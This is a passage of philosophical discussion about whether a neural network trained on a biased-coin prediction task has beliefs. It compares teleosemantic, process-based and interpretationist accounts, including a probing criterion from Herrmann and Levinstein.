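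Millikan and Dretske's approach can explain the network's state as a false belief. Training preserved the lead at flip 50 because that lead almost always showed which coin was in play, so the state indicates the 0.75 coin, and there is no such coin. But the reference agent is also wrong, since it has become nearly certain that the 0.25 coin is in play. The two differ in how they responded to the evidence, and a theory of what states are about isn't enough on its own to determine which response was better.

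If belief requires the right process, a network's answers alone can't establish that it has beliefs. Suppose one network keeps a running total until flip 50 and then keeps it fixed, while another looks up the same answers in a table. They would agree on every coin, fair or not, but only the first would be a candidate for belief. Of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, the first network does well on use, because changing the total changes its predictions, and on accuracy in training. But a probe fitted on the training coins would fail on fair ones, which counts against uniformity.

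A different network, trained on the same two coins, might predict close to 0.5 after 48 heads and 52 tails, as an agent with a uniform prior would. It would also depart from the reference agent, but Ramsey and Dennett would have no reason to deny it beliefs. If the same prior also fit its responses to other coins, they would conclude that it has a wider prior than its training tasks required.
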